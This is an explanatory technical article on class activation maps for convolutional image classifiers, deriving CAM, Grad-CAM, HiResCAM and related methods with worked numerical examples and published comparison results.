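# Attributing a convolutional network's output to filters and pixels with gradient-weighted activation maps

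## From pixels to a class score in a convolutional network

A gradient-weighted activation map is a heatmap that marks, for one image and one class, the regions that raised an image classifier's score for that class. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a program that turns pixels into one number per class through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in those steps. Such networks have dominated image recognition since 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives the winning error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 3.57% in 2015, counting an error when the right class was not among a program's five best guesses. The millions of constants in a network have no obvious individual meaning, and the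 output alone does not show which part of the photograph mattered. Gradient-weighted maps are an attempt to recover that information from the network's intermediate numbers.

### Filters, feature maps and cells

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small sets of learned weights, over these grids. A common 3×3 filter covers nine neighbouring pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies each of the 27 pixel values by its corresponding weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a single number. These numbers, kept in grid order, form the filter's feature map, written $A^k$ for filter $k$. Each position in the map is called a cell, and the number in it is an activation, written $A^k_{ij}$ for row $i$ and column $j$.

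In a grey image, a filter whose three rows are all −1, 0, 1 gives a high value at vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. Over a patch whose rows are all 0, 0, 1, the result is 3. Over an evenly lit patch it is 0, and over the mirror image of the first patch it is −3. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, the feature map is high wherever the image has an edge of this kind. Such filters are learned in training rather than written by hand. According to Birchfield, training often produces edge and blob detectors in the first layer, whatever the task.

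The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero, $\text{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$, so the −3 above becomes 0. This nonlinearity makes depth useful, because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. Each filter in the second layer then slides over all the first layer's feature maps at once. A 3×3 filter over 64 feature maps has 576 weights, and the map it produces can mark combinations of edges, such as corners or stripes.

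Max pooling and convolutions with a stride greater than 1 shrink the maps. The stride is how far a filter moves at each step, and a stride of 2 halves the map's height and width. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window, typically 2×2, and usually halves the height and width as well.

### A photograph on its way through ResNet-50

He, Zhang and colleagues introduced the ResNet family of networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2016). The 50-layer version is a convenient example. It takes in a 224×224 image. Its first layer applies 64 filters, each 7×7 with stride 2, to produce 64 maps of 112×112 cells, and a max-pooling step reduces these maps to 56×56. Four groups of layers follow. All layers whose maps have the same grid size form a resolution level.

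| Grid | Feature maps | Image block per cell | Activations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56×56 | 256 | 4×4 pixels | 802,816 |
| 28×28 | 512 | 8×8 pixels | 401,408 |
| 14×14 | 1,024 | 16×16 pixels | 200,704 |
| 7×7 | 2,048 | 32×32 pixels | 100,352 |

These sizes do not depend on what the pictures show. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) lists the same sizes for a ResNet-50 that works on telescope images. To keep the computing time per layer steady, He and colleagues doubled the number of filters whenever the side of the grid halved. Halving the side leaves a quarter of the positions, which offsets having twice as many filters that each span twice as many incoming maps. The total number of activations halves at each level, as the last column of the table shows, which contradicts Birchfield's explanation that the doubling keeps the total roughly constant.

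The layers of a ResNet are grouped into short blocks, and each block adds its input to its output, map by map. The $k$-th map at the end of a block is therefore the output of filter $k$ plus whatever arrived along the shortcut. Calling this sum "the feature map of filter $k$" is a convention that is harmless for most purposes, but some of the credit given to filter $k$ belongs to earlier filters.

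Equating a cell of the 7×7 grid with a 32×32 block of the image is similarly loose. The pixels that can affect a cell make up its receptive field, which is usually much larger than the block. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compute it by working backwards through the layers. If a result depends on $r$ neighbouring cells of a layer's output, it depends on $s \cdot r + (k - s)$ cells of that layer's input, where $k$ here is the width of the filter and $s$ its stride. After two 3×3 layers of stride 1, one cell depends on 3 cells of the second layer's input and 5 cells of the first layer's input. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, relied on this arithmetic when they built the VGG networks from stacks of 3×3 filters instead of fewer, larger ones.

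Strides make the receptive field grow quickly. Araujo and colleagues calculate a width of 212 pixels for VGG-16 and 483 pixels for ResNet-50, which is more than twice the width of the image. By their numbers, even the corner cell of ResNet-50's 7×7 grid has a field that runs from 239 pixels outside the left edge to pixel 243, past the right edge, so every pixel of the photograph can affect all 49 cells.

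Drawing each cell over its own block is still reasonable, because pixels near the centre of the receptive field have many more paths through the network to the cell and so influence it more. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence falls off in a bell curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. But the placement is an approximation, so a high activation in a cell does not prove that the evidence lay inside that cell's block.

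### Two ways to end the network

The network must still get from 2,048 small maps to 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 does this by global average pooling: it averages each feature map over its 49 cells, which leaves 2,048 numbers, and passes these to a single linear layer. The score for class $c$ is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{49} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

where $w^c_k$ is the learned weight between filter $k$ and class $c$, and $b^c$ is a constant. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this pooling as a cure for overfitting, the tendency of a large final stage to memorise its training images. That design had one feature map per class and no weights after the average. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, saw what the version with weights offers for explanation. The score is a plain sum, so one may add up its terms in any order, and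 every filter at every cell has a definite share in it.

VGG-16 uses an older design for its final layers. Its five max-pooling steps also reduce a 224×224 image to 7×7, with 512 maps. The network then flattens these maps into a single list of 25,088 activations and feeds it to a dense layer of 4,096 units, each with its own weight for every activation. A second dense layer of 4,096 units follows, then a third with one unit per class. The first dense layer has about 103 million of the network's 138 million weights, whereas the final layer of ResNet-50 has about 2 million.

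When a network flattens its feature maps before the dense layers, no single number links filter $k$ to class $c$, which complicates attribution. Each dense unit has 49 unrelated weights for the 49 cells of one feature map, so the same response can count for a class in the top left of the picture and against it in the bottom right. The two rounds of ReLU between those units and the score also make a filter's effect depend on everything else in the image.

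Position also affects accuracy. Birchfield trained two small networks to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of an image, then tested them on shapes near the corners. The network that flattened the pixels directly got 73.3% right, and the one with convolutions and a global pooling step got 100%. Because the first network also had no convolutional filters, the difference can't be attributed to global pooling alone.

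Zhou and colleagues converted several trained networks to the simpler ending by replacing the dense layers with an extra convolutional layer and global average pooling, then training further. The share of images for which the network's top guess was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Conversion also produces a different network from the one that someone wanted explained. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the best-known gradient-weighted map, avoids the conversion by using gradients, which can be computed for either ending.

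### The class score and its gradient

The number $y^c$ is the class score, or logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

Suppose the scores for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities and gives the cat about 84%. If only the dog's score changes, dropping to 0, the cat's probability rises to about 94%, even though there is no more evidence of a cat. A map based on probabilities would therefore mix evidence for the cat with evidence against the dog, so Selvaraju and colleagues use the score before softmax.

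A gradient measures how much the class score changes per small change in a number that feeds into it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which raising one pixel's red value from 232 to 233 lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%, so the estimated gradient is −0.1 percentage points per step of red. Repeating this test for every pixel would take tens of thousands of runs. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the gradients in one forward and one backward pass by multiplying the local rates of change layer by layer.

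*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) carried the backward pass all the way to the image and displayed the gradient at each pixel, a picture known as a saliency map. Gradient-weighted activation maps stop earlier, at a convolutional layer. There the gradient is

$$G^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

with one value for each cell of each feature map. It describes the network at one image only. Another photograph switches other ReLUs on and off, and the gradients change with them.

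### Three questions behind one heatmap

Attribution assigns each feature of an input a number for its contribution to a prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a feature can be a pixel, a patch or a whole object, and for a convolutional network it can also be a filter or a cell. The resulting heatmaps all look alike, and people read them as showing where the object is, where the score is sensitive and what contributed to the score, although these three things can differ.

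Localisation is the degree to which a map falls on the object that a person has outlined in the image. But a classifier learns from class labels alone, so it may rely on other parts of the image. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. An accurate map of that network would highlight the road. It would score badly on localisation but well on faithfulness, which is the degree to which a map marks what the network used.

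Sensitivity and contribution are easy to confuse because both concern the network. Let a score be $3a + 0.5b$, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 4$. The score is six times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$, yet $a$ contributes 0.3 to it and $b$ contributes 2. The gradient gives only the coefficients, 3 and 0.5, without the values of $a$ and $b$. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows this in a small regression task, where plain gradients gave three linear features a relevance of about one throughout and so failed to recover their actual effects on individual predictions. A gradient can also be zero where a contribution is large. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient on the flat part is zero, even though the input accounts for the entire rise.

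*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a feature's contribution as its effect relative to a baseline. Multiplying a gradient by the feature's value amounts to using zero as that baseline. This is awkward for pixels because zero is black, and Mucsányi and colleagues note that the pixels of a black camera would then get no credit for the class "camera". Zero is a more natural baseline for a feature map after ReLU, where it usually means that the filter's pattern was absent.

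Gradient-weighted activation maps multiply gradients by activations to measure contributions to the class score. When the score is linear in the feature maps, as with global average pooling directly after the chosen layer, the product is exact up to the constant $b^c$. Otherwise it is an estimate, and its accuracy can't be judged by looking at the map. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the book. *Saliency Maps* calls this result senseless but concedes that there is no ground truth to check it against. The map may have been wrong, or the book may have raised the score.

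### The procedure in five steps

The recipe of Selvaraju and colleagues, with the sizes for ResNet-50, runs as follows.

1. **Choose a layer.** The usual choice is the last convolutional layer, whose maps reflect whole object parts and still keep a spatial grid. ResNet-50 has 2,048 maps of 7×7 cells there.
2. **Take gradients.** Run the image forward, pick a class, and run backward from its score $y^c$ to the chosen layer. This gives a gradient $G^k_{ij}$ for every cell of every map.
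3. **Weight the feature maps.** Turn the gradients into weights and multiply the maps by them. Grad-CAM averages each map's gradients into one filter weight, $\alpha_k$, while other methods keep a separate location weight for each cell.
4. **Sum and rectify.** Add the weighted maps cell by cell and set negative totals to zero with ReLU, so that only cells with a net positive effect on the class remain. The result is a class activation map, or CAM, of 7×7 cells.
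5. **Upscale.** Enlarge the map to 224×224 by interpolating between neighbouring cells, and lay it over the photograph in colour. This last step spreads 49 numbers over 50,176 pixels.

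## Weighting each filter by the gradient of the class score

A class activation map weights each filter's feature map by a single number. In a network that ends in global average pooling, the final layer already contains such numbers, and CAM, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses them directly. Grad-CAM computes them from gradients, so it also works for networks that end differently and for earlier layers.

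### CAM: exchanging the order of summation

With global average pooling, the class score averages each feature map over its $Z$ cells (49 at the last level of ResNet-50) and then adds up the averages, weighted by $w^c_k$, and the constant $b^c$. Both sums are finite, so the order makes no difference:

$$y^c = b^c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The inner sum now has one value per cell, and these values form the class activation map:

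$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

Each value is $Z$ times what the cell adds to the score. Zhou and colleagues set $b^c$ to 0, because they say it hardly affects accuracy, and remove $Z$ by pooling with a sum instead of an average. The cells of their map therefore sum exactly to the score.

The feature maps are the same for every class, and only the weights $w^c_k$ differ. In a photograph of a domed building, the weighted map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the weighted map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

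The derivation needs average pooling, because with max pooling only the highest cell of each feature map would contribute to the score. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet with each kind of pooling. Its top guess was wrong about equally often, for 35.0% of images with average pooling and 35.6% with max pooling. The localisation error, which also counts badly placed boxes, was 56.4% with average pooling and 57.8% with max pooling. Their explanation is that low activations anywhere on the object reduce the average, so training with average pooling favours filters that respond to the whole object.

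CAM works only on networks that end in global average pooling and a linear classifier, but this restriction matters less than it once did. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, lists ResNet, ResNeXt, EfficientNet, MobileNet and even the Swin Transformer as networks with global average pooling near the classifier. CAM still can't be applied to earlier layers, such as those at the 14×14 level of ResNet-50, because the classifier has no weights for their filters.

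### Grad-CAM: the mean gradient as a filter weight

Selvaraju and colleagues replace the classifier weight with the average of the gradients over the feature map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} G^k_{ij}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues describe $\alpha^c_k$ as a partial linearisation of the network. This means treating everything between the chosen layer and the score as a linear function with one slope per filter. In a network with dense layers, each slope applies to only one image, unlike a classifier weight, which is the same for all images.

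The method can explain any number, not just a class score, as long as there is a differentiable path to it from the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a system that answers questions about photographs. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

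Most later methods keep this form. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers and found that most differ in how they compute $\alpha^c_k$, which layer they take $A^k$ from, and how they evaluate the map.

### Why the two maps agree

Suppose that global average pooling and a linear layer follow directly after the chosen feature maps. Each activation $A^k_{ij}$ then appears exactly once in the score, multiplied by $w^c_k / Z$. Its gradient is therefore

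$$G^k_{ij} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

at every cell. The mean of $Z$ equal numbers is that same number, so $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k / Z$, and

$$\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} M^c_{ij}$$

The constant $b^c$ does not affect the gradient. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map is thus CAM's map divided by $Z$, and the usual rescaling to values between 0 and 1 for display cancels this factor. If the network adds the cells instead of averaging them, as Zhou and colleagues do, there is no such factor and $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k$. The only remaining difference is the final ReLU, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out in a shorter paper on the method.

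The proof applies only when the gradient is the same at every cell of a feature map, so that averaging loses no information. In VGG-16, the dense layers give each cell its own weights, so the gradients differ between cells. Several later methods don't average the gradients for this reason.

### A worked example, and what the ReLU discards

Take two filters with 2×2 feature maps:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

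Let class $c$ have weights 3 and −1 and no constant. Each feature map has a mean of 1, so the score is $3 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1 = 2$. The gradient is 3/4 at every cell of the first map and −1/4 at every cell of the second, which gives $\alpha_1 = 0.75$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.25$. The weighted sum is

$$0.75\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.25 \\ 1.5 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its four cells add up to 2, the class score. CAM's own map is four times as large.

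The ReLU changes the right column to zeros. The cells now add up to 3 instead of 2, because the ReLU discarded −1 of evidence. The right column now looks like a region where neither filter responded. If the 3 in $A^2$ were a 30, the score would fall from 2 to −4.75, but the finished map would stay the same.

Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because they want only the features that raise the score, and because negative areas probably belong to other classes in the picture. The second reason is plausible for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but the arithmetic doesn't tie a negative cell to another object, and the second filter could equally respond to grass.

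The negative part that the ReLU discards can also be most of the map. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, left out the ReLU when they explained a VGG-16 trained on bird species. In every example they showed, the negative area was much larger than the positive one. Cai also notes that some areas do lower the score, and suggests that the map before the ReLU is the actual explanation.

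Cai treats the cells as players in a cooperative game and estimates each cell's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders in which the players could join. The estimate for a cell is a sum over all filters, so any ReLU belongs after that sum. Some later methods apply the ReLU to each filter's term before summing. A cell to which one filter adds 1 and another adds −3 then gets a value of 1, although its net effect is −2.

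The negative evidence is easy to recover. Selvaraju and colleagues flip the sign of the gradients and otherwise follow the same recipe, which in the example gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing the highlighted regions should make the network more confident of the class. Here, setting the right column of both feature maps to zero raises the score from 2 to 3. In a real photograph, removing a region means painting over pixels, which also changes other activations, so the prediction is only approximate.

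### Logit or probability

Selvaraju and colleagues chose to take the gradient of the logit $y^c$, which does not depend on the scores of the other classes. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it also shows that a logit map can look convincing for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

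A second class $d$ in the worked example shows what a logit map can miss. Let its weights be 3 and −3, so that its score is 0. With only these two classes, softmax gives $c$ a probability of 88%. Before the ReLU, the map for $d$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.75 \\ 1.5 & -2.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

and after the ReLU it is identical to the map for $c$. The classes differ only in their weights for the second filter, which counts against both of them, and the ReLU removes its effect from both maps.

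Using the probability $p_c$ as the target brings the other classes in. The derivative of softmax is $p_c(1 - p_c)$ with respect to the class's own logit and $-p_c\,p_j$ with respect to the logit of another class $j$. By the chain rule, the filter weight becomes

$$\alpha^{\text{prob}}_k = p_c \sum_{j \neq c} p_j \left(\alpha^c_k - \alpha^j_k\right)$$

Cai proves the same relation for whole maps before the ReLU: the probability map is a weighted sum of differences between the logit map of $c$ and those of the other classes, and likelier rivals weigh more. In the example, the first filter's weight is zero because both classes use it equally. The map is

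$$0.105 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which highlights the very column that the logit map left blank.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give a mathematical argument for probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, even if the amount depends on the image, but it can change the gradients of the logits. Suppose that both classes' weights for the second filter rise by 2, to 1 and −1. Every image still gets the same probabilities as before. Yet the logit map for $c$ is now

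$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.25 \\ 1.5 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the right column has gone from evidence against the class to evidence for it. The zero at which the ReLU cuts a logit map is therefore partly arbitrary. Lerma and Lucas conclude that two equally good trainings of one network could produce very different logit maps, though they did not measure how often this happens.

The gradients of probabilities vanish when the network is nearly certain. As $p_c$ approaches 1, every other $p_j$ approaches 0, and so does every term of the sum. In an example from Cai, ResNet-18 labelled a photograph "axolotl" with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and only the logit map highlighted the animal. Because of these vanishing gradients, Lerma and Lucas, who otherwise favour probabilities, think Grad-CAM may do better with logits.

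Using the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself barely changed Grad-CAM's maps. This is expected, because the gradient of $\ln p_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$, which is constant across the map, so rescaling removes it. The logarithm also does not stop the gradient from vanishing, since the factors $p_j$ remain.

Cai addresses this by using the sum of the two targets, $y^c + \ln p_c$. As $p_c$ approaches 1, the gradient of the second term fades, leaving the logit map; at lower values of $p_c$, the comparison with other classes has more influence. On a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer, the logit map for "tiger cat" wrongly highlighted the dog, while the probability map and the combined map did not. However, the combined target includes the logit itself, so a shift common to all logits still changes its map.

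Eriksson and colleagues measured how much the target matters when two classes compete. They used photographs from CUB-200, a bird species dataset, in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They blurred each photograph except where the map for a species was positive, then recorded that species' share of the top two species' combined probability.

| Species explained | Whole image | Positive regions, logit map | Positive regions, probability map |
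|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

With the probability map, the retained regions were usually enough to make the runner-up win. The test somewhat favours this map over the logit map, because it scores one species against another, and only the probability map shows that contrast. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), CAM-type methods also tended to perform better when they explained probabilities.

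### One class against a similar one

A probability map compares the class with all others at once. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, let the user choose the rival. Their target is $y^c - \gamma\,y^d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, the filter weights simply subtract:

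$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k$$

This is Grad-CAM when $\gamma = 0$. By default, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average over the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU.

Finer-CAM's main example is a photograph of a blue grosbeak, a bird that resembles the grandala except for the colour of its wings. Grad-CAM's maps for the two species were almost identical and centred on the blue body, which raises the scores for both species. Finer-CAM highlighted the wings. It needed only the classifier's weights for the grandala class, not a picture of the bird.

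Subtracting two finished maps gives a different result, because each has already passed through a ReLU. In the worked example, the finished maps for $c$ and $d$ are identical, so their difference is zero everywhere. Subtracting the weights first, with $\gamma = 1$, gives weights of 0 and 0.5, and the resulting map highlights the right column. On real images, Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps produced noise.

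A region highlighted in such a map is a reason to choose $c$ over $d$, but it may still be a reason against $c$ when taken alone. In the example, the second filter lowers the score of $c$, and stands out only because it lowers the score of $d$ even more. The highlighted region also depends on which class $c$ is compared with. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, a yellow bird, comparisons with three similar species highlighted the wing, the head and the back respectively.

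The measured gains from Finer-CAM are modest. On Birds-525, a set of bird photographs, Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels with the highest values and recorded how much more the target class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. This gap was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. They devised the measure themselves, and it scores the same contrast that Finer-CAM optimises. On the usual deletion test, which tracks only the target's probability as pixels are removed, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.079 and 0.076 (lower is better). The gap also depended on which class Finer-CAM compared with the target. It rose to 0.198 with only the runner-up, but with only the fourth-placed class it was 0.174, the same as Grad-CAM's.

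A difference of logits also addresses the objection of Lerma and Lucas, but fully only when $\gamma = 1$, because a shift common to all logits then cancels. At the default $\gamma = 0.6$, 40% of the shift remains.

### The 2016 table of design choices

When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they compared several variants by top-1 localisation error on the ImageNet validation images. For each image, they computed the map for the network's top guess, kept the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected region. An image counted as an error if the guess was wrong or the box overlapped too little with the one a person had drawn around the object.

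| Variant | Top-1 localisation error (%) |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM as published | 59.65 |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98 |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19 |
| Maximum of the gradients instead of the mean | 59.96 |
| Backward pass with "guided" ReLU | 59.14 |
| Backward pass with "deconvolution" ReLU | 83.95 |

The last two variants change how gradients pass backward through the network's ReLUs. The deconvolution rule lets through only positive gradients, and the guided rule also requires the ReLU's activation to be positive.

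The ReLU makes by far the largest difference among the first four rows. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to negative values that arise when several classes are present. The processing of the map probably contributes too. Rescaling the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1 can lift negative cells above the threshold of 15% of the maximum, which would otherwise exclude them even without a ReLU. In the worked example, the top right cell rises from −0.25 to 0.22 and ends up inside the box. The 15-point difference is therefore evidence that the ReLU helps with drawing boxes, but it does not show that negative evidence is unimportant to the network.

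Absolute gradients gave a lower error than the published method, even though they remove the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it. In the worked example, they change the filter weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and highlight the right column, which can improve a box if the object extends there. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the signs because the maps looked worse without them and because most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map that would fit any class. The guided rule also lowered the error slightly, but it made the maps of different classes harder to tell apart.

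Taking the maximum gradient instead of the mean made almost no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that a maximum is more sensitive to noise. The two would be identical if global average pooling were applied directly to the feature maps, because the gradient would then be the same at every position in a map.

Localisation error also depends on the classifier's accuracy. With ten crops of each image instead of the one used in the table, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had a localisation error of 56.51%, slightly lower than the 57.20% for CAM on the converted VGG network. But the original VGG-16 misclassified 30.38% of the images, and the converted network misclassified 33.40%. Subtracting these errors leaves 26.13% of images on which Grad-CAM had the right class but a bad box, against 23.80% for CAM. Grad-CAM's lower error therefore came from the more accurate network, which it can use unmodified,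 and its boxes were slightly worse.

None of these figures measures faithfulness, because a variant scores better when its boxes match the ones people drew, whether or not the network used the pixels inside them.

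## Averaging the gradient over the map or keeping it at each location

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which loses information whenever the gradient varies across the map, as it does in VGG-16 and at the earlier layers of a ResNet. The later methods Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM average the gradients differently. HiResCAM and LayerCAM don't average them, and keep a separate weight for each location.

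### What the mean loses

Take the two feature maps from the earlier worked example:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This time the network flattens them and passes them to a single dense layer without a constant, so a filter can have a different weight at each cell. Because the score is linear in the activations, these weights are also the gradients. Let them be

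$$G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first filter raises the score at the top left and lowers it at the bottom left. A filter that detects blue might do this for the class "airliner", if blue at the top of a photograph suggests sky and blue at the bottom suggests water.

Multiplying each activation by its own gradient and adding the two filters gives

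$$G^1 \odot A^1 + G^2 \odot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. The four cells add up to 6, the class score, and the bottom left cell lowered that score by 2.

Grad-CAM averages first. Both gradient maps have a mean of 0.5, so its map is

$$0.5\,A^1 + 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The only cell that counted against the class now has the same positive value as the cell that counted most for it. The final ReLU can't correct this because the value is already positive. *MetaCAM* (2023) also notes that a negative gradient at one cell can be lost in a positive average, causing the map to highlight the wrong area.

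Grad-CAM can also highlight a cell that has no effect. If the −1 in $G^1$ were 0, the bottom-left cell would have no effect on the score, but the mean of $G^1$ would rise to 0.75 and Grad-CAM would give that cell 1.5, as much as any other cell in the map. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) calls this a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires that a feature that doesn't influence the output receive no credit. The violation can happen whenever the gradient varies over the map.

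### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging step:

$$L^c = \sum_k G^k \odot A^k$$

The map that added up to 6 above is a HiResCAM map. For display, HiResCAM applies the same ReLU and rescaling as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's filter weight can scale a whole feature map or flip its sign, but the relative sizes of the cells stay the same, whereas HiResCAM's location weights can enlarge one cell and flip the sign of its neighbour.

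HiResCAM comes with a guarantee for the last convolutional layer of a network in which exactly one dense layer follows. The score is then

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

and the gradient at each cell is the weight $w^k_{ij}$ itself. The products that HiResCAM adds up are therefore the same products that the network adds up to compute the score. Each cell's value is its exact contribution, and the whole map adds up to $y^c - b^c$. Grad-CAM averages the 49 weights of a filter before multiplying, a step that occurs nowhere in the network's calculation.

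The guarantee concerns cells, not pixels, since each cell's receptive field extends far beyond its own block of the image.

VGG-16 does not meet the condition because it has three dense layers, and the earlier layers of any network do not meet it either. Draelos and Carin state that in these cases neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM provably highlights only relevant locations, and that they know of no gradient-based method with this guarantee for every architecture. They recommend choosing a network that meets the condition for sensitive uses.

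With a second dense layer, a gradient can be zero where a contribution is large. Let the score depend on two cells $a$ and $b$ through

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

When $a = b = 1$, the score is 1 but both gradients are zero, so the HiResCAM map is blank even though removing both cells would reduce the score to 0.

*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* addresses this case by applying integrated gradients to the feature maps. This method averages the gradients along a straight path from a background signal, usually all zeros, to the actual activations, instead of using only the gradient at those activations. In the example, the gradient for each cell is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average of 0.5 gives each cell a credit of 0.5, and the credits add up to the score. This requires many backward passes instead of one.

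Part of the guarantee holds whatever layers follow the activation map. If the score does not depend on a cell at all, the cell's gradient is zero and HiResCAM leaves it blank. With several dense layers, however, a blank cell may still have affected the score, and the size of a highlighted value is only an estimate of that cell's contribution.

### Faithful maps look worse to people

To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one dense layer without global average pooling. They trained both on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of objects, and computed maps for its 1,449 validation images. In the ResNet, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions of the cells ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 because, as the proof established, its map equals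 the true contributions by construction, so the experiment measures only Grad-CAM's departure from them.

Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of the objects slightly better. Draelos and Carin measured the overlap between the thresholded map and the annotated object as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. The IoU was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM in the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9%, respectively, in the DenseNet. They chose the best threshold for each method, class and model, so a poorly chosen threshold does not explain the difference.

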